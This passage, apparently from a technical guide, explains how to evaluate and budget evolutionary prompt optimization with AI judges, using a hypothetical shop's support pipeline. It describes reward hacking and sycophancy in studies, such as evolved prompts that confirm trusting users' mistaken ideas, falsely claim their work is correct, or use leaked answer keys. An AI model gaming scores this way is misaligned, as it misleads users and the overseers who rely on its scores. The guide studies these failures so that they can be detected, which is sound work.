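Elganayni and colleagues trace this to the judges' comments. The strict judge mainly objected to content that answers should have left out, and the prompts evolved with it filled up with prohibitions and details from particular cases. One prompt forbids discussing specific articles of the criminal code in a defamation case. Others contain legal-sounding terms that don't belong to any real method. The lenient judge mainly pointed out what was missing, and the prompts evolved with it described general ways to organize an answer. A search that used the lowest score from several judges gained only 0.79 points by its own measure, possibly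 because the judges' comments conflicted.

Elganayni and colleagues recommend using lenient judges for optimization, but two judges are too few to support that. The judges differ in much more than leniency, and leniency that only added the same amount to every score wouldn't change which prompt wins. Qwen3-32B is also one of the models that answered the questions, and Qwen3-235B comes from the same family, so the lenient judge might have suited those models for other reasons.

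The study also provides little evidence on whether the legal answers improved. Both judges could share an error, such as a preference for length. To check, Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest score gains. They found the new answers more methodical and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer. Ten answers chosen for their large gains can't represent all 2,541, and nobody compared the rest with an independent legal assessment. Transfer between judges, like the regrading by Wu and colleagues, only makes it less likely that the gains came from exploiting a single judge.

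### Can a reader see exploitation in the prompt?

People can read an evolved prompt, unlike a retrained model's weights. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (updated June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested whether this makes exploitation easier to find. They ran GEPA on three tasks whose scoring they had deliberately made exploitable.

In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and following the hint raised the score. In the second, simulated users described mistaken or speculative ideas, and agreeing with those who trusted AI advice uncritically raised the score. The third is closest to the shop's situation. A model built a chain of words and criticized its own work, and another model read the criticism before grading the chain. Admitting a weak link could lower the grade, so the model did better by confidently claiming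 that everything was correct.

Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the strategy openly. One told the model to look through records of earlier conversations, classify the user as a skeptic or a believer, and then contradict skeptics and confirm believers' ideas. Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to raise the score. Those models' written reasoning revealed their strategies less consistently on all three tasks.

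The prompts were also easier to repair. Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete the exploitative instructions. Exploitation became less frequent and true performance improved, so the prompts had also contained useful advice. Sometimes the model missed a less obvious instruction, which still encouraged exploitation, though less strongly than the full prompt. And if a model already exploits a score without being told to, the strategy need not appear in the prompt. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism even before optimization.

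A planted flaw is also easier to recognize than an unknown one. Any reader would object to an instruction to confirm a trusting user's delusions. But Wahi's fixed preamble could be mistaken for a house style, and a *reply* prompt that asks for "a full explanation of the relevant policy" looks like sensible advice for a shop assistant. The reader can see that the prompt will make replies longer, but not whether customers want longer replies or whether the length only raises the judge's score.

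## What keeps the judge's score tied to real quality?

The shop can reduce or detect the judge's systematic error by improving the judge, adding other judges, using checks that involve no judge, or asking people. Using more tickets or reading the prompt carefully does not remove this error.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

One way to correct a judge is to tell it what it gets wrong. Wahi's production study tried this with the judge that rated source code from 1 to 5. Over six rounds, a program compared the judge's scores for 54 directories with reference scores.

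| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Directories matched | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original grading guide | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
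| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 produced no gain in exact agreement. In round 6, Wahi kept the guide's wording but had the judge write its rationale before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A language model writes its output in order, so a score written first can't depend on the rationale, and the model may then write the rationale just to justify that score.

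The change takes almost no effort, so the shop should make it, but the evidence for it is weak. The gain is five directories over round 5 and only three over the original guide, from single runs on one model family. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model scored the other 39, after being tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, so the table mostly measures agreement between two models.

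The final prompt had also reached 80% agreement on a 15-directory subset used for tuning. If those are the 15 that the engineers scored, the judge matched the reference scores on 12 of them but on only 16 of the other 39. In that case, either the prompt overfitted to the tuning cases, or the labelling model differs from the engineers more than its average error suggests.

### Judges tuned on human scores

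Rewriting a judge's prompt has worked better when a search program did it using human scores as the reference. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) used 600 German and English e-commerce conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. A judge scored 500 turns in sequence, and at intervals one of five optimizers, including GEPA, revised the judge's prompt using the human scores for earlier turns. Code calculated the average distance between the judge's scores and the human scores.

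To test how well the tuning lasts, the mix of scores was changed abruptly after turn 214. The table shows how much the revised prompt reduced error compared with the original prompt, on streams that began with low human scores. Negative numbers mean the revised prompt did worse. Each figure is the median of three runs.

| Judge and method of revision | Just before the change | Just after | After the last revision |
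|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new grading guides | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA and then worked examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, new grading guides | 59.2% | −11.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% |

Changing only the grading guide more than halved the error before the shift, which seems to contradict Wahi's result. One likely reason is that the program tried twelve new guides at each revision and kept one only if it did better on human-scored cases. The starting prompt, which a model had written from a description of the criteria, may also have left more room for improvement.

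However, some of the gain may not help with selection. If people mostly give low scores, a judge can reduce its average error just by scoring everything low, much as Wahi's broken judge did by giving everything a 3, without getting better at telling good replies from bad. The sharp loss after the shift fits this explanation, but it also fits ordinary overfitting to earlier cases, and Kleinkop and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. The shop should therefore also test how often its judge picks the reply that people prefer.

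Evolutionary search causes a shift of its own, because by the tenth generation the judge is grading replies quite unlike those the shop first tested it on. In *PromptOps*, revising the grading guide as soon as recent errors rose gave a median error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 when revisions followed a fixed schedule. But that experiment had an immediate human score for every turn, while the shop would have to collect new human grades on replies from its recent candidates.

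A judge with several criteria may need separate feedback on each. *When Gradients Collide* (2026), which optimizes prompts for judges of summaries, found that combining criteria in one feedback request reduced the measured specificity of the feedback from 8.78 to 4.25.

### When do several judges help?

Averaging several judges removes errors that they make independently. If k judges are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average is only as good as that of

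k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

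In the earlier shop example, the judge's systematic error varied between candidates with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging nine independent judges would reduce that to 0.5, but nine judges with this correlation would reduce it only to about 1.0. If every judge scores long replies too high by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that bias. A panel also doesn't remove the luck that comes from the choice of tickets.

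Kohli also compared the panel's majority vote with its best single member on three datasets. The panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, and the best member scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped. But finding the best member requires human labels, so a panel may be the safer choice without them.

Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they look. On the first dataset they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

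Neither study used the panel to guide a search, where shared errors could do more damage because selection favours whatever all the judges overrate. The one direct test, on Swiss law questions, had discouraging results. Elganayni and colleagues evolved a prompt using the lowest of several judges' scores as its fitness. It gained 0.99 points when scored by the lenient judge alone and lost 0.78 when scored by the strict one, while prompts evolved with each judge on its own gained 4.20 and 2.79. This was a single search with one answering model, so it doesn't rule out other ways of combining judges.

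A second judge is probably more useful if the search never sees its scores. The shop could select with one judge and then have a model from a different developer grade the winner and the starting version. As in the law experiment, this can reveal when the winner's score comes from exploiting the first judge's quirks, but not when it comes from exploiting a preference both judges share.

### Checks that a judge can't overrule

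Mechanical checks can detect some failures without relying on a judge. In Wahi's loop, each change to the prompt must pass a set of these checks before the model reviewer sees it, and the reviewer can still reject it. If the pass rate falls after an approved change, the program restores the old prompt.

The checks allow at most one new example and normally two edits to the instructions. They look for added text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still loads and asks for the same output format. Wahi recorded 13 rejections over roughly 50 iterations.

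| Reason for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Change added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the grading guide | 1 |
| Candidate passed an impossible case | 1 |

The model reviewer approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer only reads the proposed text, and a prompt's behavior is hard to predict from its text. These approvals are good evidence for measuring every change and being ready to undo it.

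The total of 13 is harder to interpret. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed three and the check allowed one. The placeholder appears in the list of automatic rejections, but Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Wahi also gives no count of harmful changes that passed every check. Undoing changes that lower the pass rate can't stop judge exploitation when a judge decides what passes, because exploitation raises the pass rate, as the preamble full of favoured terms would easily have done.

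An impossible case is one that no candidate can pass without cheating. Wahi created the first one by accident, when the answer key for one contract treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. Candidates that had found the stored answers passed this case, which exposed the leak. On six sets of cases, runs with access to the answers all scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

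The shop could add a ticket whose answer key requires a reference number that appears in neither the ticket nor the articles. A candidate that supplies the number has seen the key. A careless judge might pass a reply without the number, so code should check for it. This test can't detect a candidate that uses leaked answers on other tickets but omits the number on this one.

Searches that edit code need further checks. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends scanning for forbidden functions, confirming code outside the editable blocks is unchanged, and keeping the scoring code in a file the model can't see. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input and investigating any that finish suspiciously fast. For the shop, the repeat run only makes sense for code steps such as the date check, because model calls can vary between runs.

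### How held-out cases wear out

In Wahi's largest test, the program withheld 19 of 100 cases from the models that wrote the changes. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 on the 19. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be coincidence, but the gain on the 19 amounts to only two more passes. Even if no case got worse and only two results changed, both would be improvements a quarter of the time by chance, assuming each was equally likely to change in either direction.

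Each time a held-out score influences the search, the held-out cases become less useful as a test. Suppose the shop swaps two sentences in its *reply* prompt. The swap makes no difference on average, but on the fifty held-out tickets it happens to fix two failures and cause one new one, so the shop keeps it. After ten such changes, the prompt might pass ten more of those fifty tickets but no more of next week's tickets. This can happen even though the search received only ten yes-or-no decisions, without any of the tickets or scores.

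Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a method called REUSE to allow for this. It gives the search only the decision about each candidate, and it demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. It looks at the cases on which the candidate and the current version differ, and calculates how likely the candidate would be to win at least that many of them by tossing coins. The candidate can replace the current version only if that probability is at most

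δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (m + 1)(m + 2) · C(t − 1, m) · K^(m+1)]

where α is the accepted risk of making any false replacement during the whole search, t is the round, m is the number of replacements so far and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, m) counts the ways in which those m replacements could have been spread over the earlier rounds. Each possible history could have led to different candidates, so the formula divides the risk among all of them. (REUSE also sets aside part of δ for estimating the total improvement. The calculation that follows ignores that part.)

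With α at 5% and one candidate per round, δ is 0.0125 in the first round, so a candidate that loses no cases must win at least seven. In the tenth round, after two replacements, δ is about one in a million, and the candidate must win twenty cases without a loss. The shop has twenty selection tickets, so the candidate would have to pass all of them and the current version would have to fail all of them.

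Sun and colleagues had thousands of cases for their search for better programs to classify forest types. They scored programs by accuracy, a programmatic metric, and checked each replacement on 50,000 separate examples. Up to 20.7% of replacements were false improvements under the other selection rules, compared with none under REUSE. REUSE's final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives, so the false replacements seem to have done little lasting harm. The guarantee also covers only the score. With a judge, REUSE would establish that the judge's average score had really risen, but not that the replies were better.

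A shop with fifty held-out tickets is better off using them only once. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) follows this rule in a search that improves agents acting in a physical environment. After fifteen rounds, the researchers froze every saved version and only then tested each one on ten new starting conditions for each of 22 tasks. Each point on the resulting progress curve therefore summarizes 220 runs that had no influence on the search. Deploying the version that scored highest on such a curve would let luck affect the selection again, so the shop should choose its version before it opens the held-out tickets.

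### Which replies should people read?

Human reviewers should spend most of their limited time on the winning candidate, because its score is likely to be more inflated than a typical candidate's. Its replies may also be the least like those the shop used to test its judge.

The main sample should be random. The shop could draw thirty held-out tickets and have staff grade the replies from the winner and the starting version, in random order and without knowing which version wrote each reply. If the judge scores the winner 1.2 points higher and staff score it 0.3 higher on the same scale, about 0.9 points of the apparent gain are the judge's error. If staff instead choose between two replies, a coin toss gives a rough standard. With no real preference, they will still choose the winner at least 15 times out of 20 about 2% of the time.

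A smaller, targeted sample is better for finding replies that exploit the judge. It should include the replies whose scores rose most, the longest replies, and those on which two judges disagree. Such a sample can't show the average improvement, and neither can the ten legal answers that Elganayni and colleagues read. Replies from a few candidates that narrowly lost are also worth reading. If people prefer them to the winner's replies, the judge's scores are causing the search to discard good candidates.

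People should also read the winning prompt. Wahi suggests asking whether each rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. "The BrewPro 300 is a kettle" would still be correct, but "Apologize for the delay at the Leeds depot" probably comes from one ticket. Readers can also notice faults that nobody has written a check for, like the placeholder that replaced a grading guide.

Staff have biases too, and a long, polite reply may impress them, so they should at least check its facts against the help articles. After deployment, the shop can also count how many customers write again about the same problem.

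### Accepting a winner

For the shop, a sensible procedure would be:

1. Before the search, set aside the held-out tickets, choose a second judge that the search will never use, and add an impossible case to the selection tickets.
2. During the search, run the mechanical checks before any scoring. Keep every earlier version so that a change can be undone.
3. Stop the search and name one winner. If it passed the impossible case, find the leak and discard the affected results.
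4. Read the winning prompt and any changed code. Remove rules that fit only particular tickets, then rerun the selection cases to see whether the score holds.
5. Freeze the winner. Run it and the starting version once on the held-out tickets, and have both judges grade the replies.
6. Have people compare a random sample of those replies blind, then read the targeted sample.
7. Deploy the winner only if people prefer its replies and find no serious new fault, such as an invented refund date. If they disagree with the judges, follow the people.
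8. If the winner fails, keep the starting version. The held-out tickets can serve as selection cases in the next search, which will need new held-out tickets.
9. If the winner passes, deploy it to a small share of customers first, and return to the old version if complaints or repeat messages increase.

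## What does evaluation cost, and how can it be cut?

The final check on the shop's fifty held-out tickets takes only a hundred runs, but the search that produces the winner can take thousands. Its cost is roughly

cost = G × N × n × (r + k·j)

where G is the number of generations, N is the number of candidates scored in each, and n is the number of selection cases. One pipeline run costs r, one judge call costs j, and each run needs k judge calls. Ten generations of ten candidates on 100 cases, with three judge calls per run, take 10,000 runs and 30,000 judge calls. Each of the shop's runs contains three model calls, so the total is 60,000 calls, half of them for judging. Writing the hundred candidates would add perhaps a few hundred.

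Comparing candidates in pairs takes more judge calls than grading them individually. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders on 100 cases takes 9,000 calls per generation, while grading each run three times takes 3,000. With twenty candidates, the figures are 38,000 and 6,000. The Prompt Duel Optimizer avoids most of these comparisons by choosing which pairs to judge.

### What searches have spent

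Wahi recorded every token used in one round of improvement on 100 contract cases. Running the test cases used about 45 million tokens, roughly 3,000 times the 15,000 or so used to devise and review the change. The ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it comes from a single run.

The imbalance also appears in searches over single prompts. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluation took 97% of the input tokens in its experiments, which used exact match as the score. It also estimates that an EvoPrompt search at its original settings, with 5 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens, would have cost about $34 with GPT-4.1 or $300 with Claude Opus 4 at 2025 prices.

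GEPA's searches with Qwen3-8B took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of these were used for validation, whose scores are used to choose between candidates but give the rewriting model nothing to learn from. The largest search, on HoVer, had 300 validation cases. Each new candidate that was accepted took 306 rollouts, including a small test before validation, so the budget allowed at most 22 such candidates. Running GEPA with GPT-4.1 mini on six benchmarks cost $86. A workflow that reads long contracts and needs several judge calls per case would cost far more.

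### How many cases does a small gain need?

Suppose the shop wants to detect a gain of three percentage points when candidates pass about 70% of tickets. It wants to find a real gain of that size 80% of the time (the test's power), and to report a difference between equal candidates only 5% of the time. If each candidate runs on its own random sample, the number of cases per candidate is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

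where p is the pass rate and δ is the difference. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.03, the answer is about 3,700.

Running both candidates on the same cases is much cheaper, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. If d is the share of such cases, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

and with disagreement on 10% of cases, the shop needs about 860. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a gain of 1.5 points would need roughly four times as many.

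The shop's twenty selection tickets are far too few to detect a three-point improvement. To reach the 5% level, a candidate must win at least six tickets and lose none, which is a lead of 30 points. A search can still make progress with weaker evidence, since not every selection has to be right, but claiming that the final prompt is three points better requires the larger sample.

With a judge, the shop must also decide whether to use more tickets or more grades per ticket. Suppose two candidates run on the same tickets, and repeated grades of one reply have a standard deviation of one point. With 600 model calls per candidate, the shop can run 150 tickets with one grade each or 100 tickets with three grades each. The table gives the standard error, in points, of the measured difference between the candidates, which depends on how much their true difference varies from ticket to ticket.

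| Standard deviation of the true difference | 150 tickets, one grade | 100 tickets, three grades |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 points | 0.12 | 0.10 |

When candidates behave differently, testing them on more tickets is better than grading each reply several times. Closely related candidates give such similar replies that the judge's inconsistency is the main source of noise, so repeated grades are better for them. The shop could therefore use one grade per reply early in the search and three near the end.

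### Small tests before large ones

*HoMe* (2026), which optimizes the memory systems of AI assistants, breaks evaluation cost down into the number of full evaluations, the number of cases in each, and the average cost per case. The easiest way to run fewer full evaluations is to reject weak candidates beforehand.

*HoMe* first rejects candidates that crash. It also blocks candidates that change only prompts or settings until the search moves from exploring to refining. The optimizer proposed many of these because they were easy to write, and later code changes could make the tuning obsolete. But a pipeline that needed only a better-worded prompt would have to wait until the refining stage to get it.

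GEPA's gate is the three-case test, which takes six rollouts. Suppose a child prompt passes 8% of cases that its parent fails, and fails 2% that its parent passes, for a net gain of six percentage points. On three random cases with pass-or-fail scores, it has only a 21% chance of beating the parent. A child that is no better than its parent, with 5% of cases changing in each direction, has a 13% chance. The gate therefore discards about four out of five children that are better by this much, and accepts them only modestly more often than children that are no better.

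Finding one better child that passes takes fewer than five attempts on average, or about 28 rollouts, while validating a single child on 300 cases takes 300 rollouts. A useful change should pass more often than estimated here, because the child is tested on the cases that its new prompt was written to fix.

The gate becomes less efficient as prompts improve. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites Zhou and Cheng's observation that GEPA wastes rollouts when the parent has a perfect score on the minibatch, because no edit follows. A parent that passes 90% of cases has a perfect score on 73% of three-case minibatches.

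### Racing

A race tests all candidates on a few cases at a time and drops those that fall clearly behind. CAPO, the prompt optimizer by Zehle and colleagues, keeps ten prompts and adds four children per generation. These fourteen prompts race on 300 selection cases, divided into ten blocks of thirty.

1. Run every remaining prompt on the next block.
2. For each pair of prompts, subtract their scores case by case and compute t = m / (s/√n), where m is the mean difference, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of cases so far.
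3. Drop a prompt when enough others are significantly better to fill all ten places.
4. Stop when ten prompts remain. If more than ten survive the last block, keep those with the highest averages.

Suppose one prompt beats a rival on five cases in the first block and loses on one. The mean difference is 0.133 and the t-statistic is 1.68. This difference is significant at the lenient 20% level that CAPO uses, but not at the usual 5% level.

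Across fifteen combinations of model and dataset, racing reduced the number of evaluations by 44% on average (range 22% to 59%). On one news-classification task, a budget of 5 million input tokens allowed more than 70 generations with racing and about 19 without it.

The extra generations did not lead to better prompts. Final accuracy was 89.2% on news and 75.0% on school mathematics without racing, and 88.8% and 73.7% with racing, differences within one standard deviation. Racing produced good prompts sooner, so it is most useful when the budget is too small for the search to level off. The scores came from exact match. An AI judge would add noise, which would probably make eliminations slower or less reliable.

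The main error in racing is dropping a good prompt because it does badly on the first blocks. Zehle and colleagues don't correct for the large number of comparisons, because a stricter test would eliminate fewer prompts. Dropping a prompt only when several others beat it gives some protection, but the same unrepresentative block can skew all of those comparisons. With the significance level loosened to 50%, accuracy fell to 87.4% on news but rose to 75.9% on mathematics. Shuffling the blocks in each generation raised accuracy slightly on both tasks, perhaps because prompts no longer adapted to the early blocks. It also made stored scores less useful, so the search completed fewer generations.

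### Successive halving and bandits

Successive halving follows a fixed schedule instead of a statistical test. As *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes it, the program drops the worse half of the candidates after each stage and doubles the budget of every survivor. For P prompts and a total of B runs, *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) gives the number of cases per prompt in the first stage as

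b = B / (P log₂ P)

With 32 prompts and 1,600 runs, b is 10.

| Stage | Prompts | Cases per prompt | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 5 | 2 | 160 | 320 |

Halving gives the last two prompts 160 cases each, compared with 50 per prompt if the budget were divided equally. The same schedule takes 960 runs if each stage keeps the earlier results and adds only new cases, as the Hyperband-based method does. However, the survivors' scores then still include any lucky results from the first stage.

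With only ten cases per prompt, the first stage can eliminate the best prompt by chance. If that prompt has a true pass rate of 80% and the other 31 have 70%, the probability is nearly one in four, assuming that the prompts' results are independent. *Hyperband* (2016) reduces this risk by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. One run might begin with 32 prompts on ten cases each and another with eight prompts on forty. This protects against one bad choice of schedule, but it splits the budget between runs.

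Both methods are related to the multi-armed bandit problem. In one version, best-arm identification, each action ("arm") returns a random reward from its own fixed distribution, and the goal is to find the arm with the highest average reward (*Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, 2021). For prompts, each candidate is an arm, and running it on one test case is a pull. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) names TRIPLE as a method that treats prompt selection this way, with a fixed number of pulls.

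*HERO* (2026) uses an adaptive version to improve prompts that generate programs, and bases fitness on whether those programs give correct results when run. In each round, it tests four candidates on the same 50 of 250 examples, then assigns two more batches of 50 to whichever candidates seem worth testing further. This takes 300 candidate runs, instead of the 1,000 needed to test all four on every example. *HERO* accepts the best candidate if its estimated gain over the current prompt is more than one percentage point.

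That threshold is low for such small samples. Even if one candidate gets both extra batches, the standard error is at least about 1.2 points, so many accepted gains will be due to chance. *HERO* partly makes up for this by running another race at the end among all the prompts it has saved. This final race uses 75% of the runs that a full comparison would need, so the method tests prompts most carefully when making its most important choice.

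### Stopping early and changing the order

Grießhaber and colleagues compared four ways to reduce the computation needed to evaluate each prompt in an EvoPrompt-style search. The full version of the search ran for ten generations and scored ten prompts per generation on 200 cases, using programmatic metrics and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over ten tasks.

| Strategy | Change in final score (points) | Evaluation tokens, share of full cost | Running time, share of full time |
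|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed smaller sample | −2.28 | 33.5% | 55.6% |
| Early stopping | −1.43 | 31.0% | 53.2% |
| Early stopping, shortest cases first | +0.11 | 28.3% | 43.6% |
| Early stopping, hardest cases first | −0.50 | 25.5% | 42.8% |

In the first generation, early stopping ends a test when the running average has moved by less than 0.001 per case over the last ten cases. The average can meet this rule while still being inaccurate, because after n cases each new case moves it by an amount proportional to 1/n, while its standard error shrinks only with 1/√n. For example, after 100 cases with a 90% pass rate, another pass moves the average by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the standard error is still 3 points.

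In later generations, the test stops if the child has not been ahead of its better parent at any point in the last ten cases. The rule ignores the first twenty cases, but this does little to protect a child that starts slowly. A child that is three points better than its parent, and gets a different result on 10% of cases, still has a nearly even chance of not being ahead after twenty cases.

Putting short cases first saves tokens but favours prompts that handle short inputs well. In the shop, the long tickets from customers with three problems would come last, and many candidates would never be tested on them. Putting the parent's hardest cases first assumes that the child will do no worse on the easy ones, but the evolved agents that Wang and colleagues examined often failed tasks that the starting agent could solve.

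Despite these problems, the two ordered strategies cut evaluation tokens by about three-quarters with almost no average loss. The difference between +0.11 and −0.50 is too small to show which order is better, given how much evolutionary searches vary between random seeds. A fixed smaller sample did clearly worse on average while using a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the choice of cases matters as well as their number.

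### Choosing informative cases

*Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that most prompt optimizers score candidates on a random sample of cases. Some cases are more useful than others. A case that every candidate passes can't help choose between them, and two cases that always give the same result provide little more information than one.

*LEVI* uses both ideas to build a small set of cases for prompt search. It first runs a group of calibration candidates on a larger pool. It then favours cases on which the candidates' scores vary widely, and penalizes cases whose scores correlate strongly with those of cases already chosen. This works only while new candidates resemble the calibration group. A ticket that all the early prompts failed would look uninformative, although it might reveal the first real improvement.

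The alternative is to update the set during the search. *Select Smarter, Not More* (2026) compares this to a computerized exam that picks questions to separate the students taking it. With 20 chosen cases, its method matched ordinary evaluation on 30 to 50 and used 35 to 60% fewer tokens. But if the set changes too much between rounds, a higher score may only mean that the cases were easier. *HoMe* also changes its cases each round, so it compares candidates on the cases they share and accounts for the difficulty of the rest.

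*CRAFT* (2026) divides the selection cases into eight clusters by meaning and uses one cluster per round, so it needs an eighth of the validation calls. According to the paper, this avoids one random sample being easier than another, but clusters by topic could differ in difficulty even more than random samples do. In the shop, one round might contain only delivery tickets, and a prompt that excels at guarantee claims could be eliminated before the guarantee round. *CRAFT* reduces this problem by averaging each prompt's scores over all the rounds it has survived. Taking a few tickets from every cluster in each round seems safer and would need the same number of calls.

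### Reusing runs

The program should store its results and reuse them. CAPO stores each prompt's block scores, so a surviving prompt runs only on blocks where it hasn't been scored. A pipeline can also reuse parts of a run. If a child changes only the *reply* prompt, the shop can reuse the parent's stored labels and articles and rerun just the last module. Each ticket then takes two model calls instead of four, including one call to the judge. If the child changes *classify*, nothing can be reused, because every later step may receive different input.

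Stored results can hide how much a pipeline varies. Agrawal and colleagues used a cache in their chip-code experiments to remove random variation, so that any improvement would come from changes to the prompts. But a customer-service system's quality depends partly on that variation. If a prompt invents a refund date in one reply out of five, the error may not appear in any of the stored replies, so the shop should rerun its finalists without the cache. It should also discard stored results when the help articles, the model or the judge changes.

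### Cheap judges first

Checks differ so much in the compute they use that their order matters. In Wahi's system, mechanical checks use almost no compute, a model's review of a proposed change takes on the order of 10,000 tokens, and a full evaluation takes on the order of 10 million. The review therefore saves as many tokens as it uses if it correctly stops one bad change per thousand changes reviewed.

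A cheap reviewer does little harm by approving a bad change, because without the reviewer that change would have gone to full evaluation anyway. Rejecting a good change is worse, because the change never gets a full evaluation and the loss goes unmeasured. The shop could send a random tenth of the rejected candidates to full evaluation to estimate how often this happens.

Cheap judges can also grade the replies. Suppose ten candidates each answer 100 tickets, and a small judge costs a tenth as much as a large one. If the small judge grades everything and the large one regrades only the top three candidates, the cost falls by 60%. But the large judge never grades a candidate that the small one wrongly scores below the top three. For example, a small judge that scores long replies too highly might select only wordy candidates, leaving the large judge to choose among those.

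### A staged budget for the shop

The shop could combine several of these savings. It might first test 100 children alongside their parents on three tickets each, which takes 600 runs. If thirty children pass, running them on thirty tickets each takes 900 more runs, and running the best ten on another seventy each takes 700. The total is 2,200 runs instead of 10,000. With one grade per reply in the first two stages and three in the last, the judge makes 3,600 calls instead of 30,000.

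The shop should use some of the saved runs for the final comparison. A judge doesn't need stored answers, so the shop can draw 860 fresh tickets from its archive and run both the winner and the starting version on all of them. This adds 1,720 runs and keeps the total below 4,000. If the judge's verdicts on the two versions differ for about 10% of the tickets, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of three percentage points in the judge's pass rate.

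## Does evolution beat simpler search at the same cost?

The shop's staged budget of just under 4,000 runs is also enough for a search without evolution. A model could write a hundred *reply* prompts independently, the judge could grade each on twenty tickets, and the shop could keep the best. If that works as well as evolution, the shop doesn't need a population, merges or a rule for choosing parents.

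### What a fair comparison needs

Both searches should get the same number of rollouts and judge calls. With 520 rollouts and twenty selection tickets, GEPA can accept at most twenty new prompts, while independent sampling can grade 26 prompts. Both searches should also start from the same instructions and receive the same feedback, if they can use it. Each search should run with several seeds, and the final score should not influence selection.

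Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on a circle-packing problem. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. A rival tested without the hints could easily look like a worse search method. Stopping rules can also differ. In *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which adapts two prompt optimizers to multi-agent systems, GEPA continues until five full validations bring no improvement, while MIPRO gets three trials.

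| Rival to evolution | How it searches | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Writes many prompts separately and keeps the best | Parents and feedback |
| Greedy rewriting | Always revises the current best prompt | A population |
| Bayesian choice | Uses past scores to pick which combination of instructions and worked examples to try next | Rewriting in response to failures |
| Reasoning agent | Decides for itself what to test, revise or abandon | A fixed search procedure |
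| Reinforcement learning | Changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely | Text feedback and a readable result |

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that has a model answer the same question several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make answers scoring above the group's average more likely. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, with twelve answers to each of four questions per step. The full 500 steps took 24,000 rollouts, about six times GEPA's average. The table gives test scores.

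| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Reported average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

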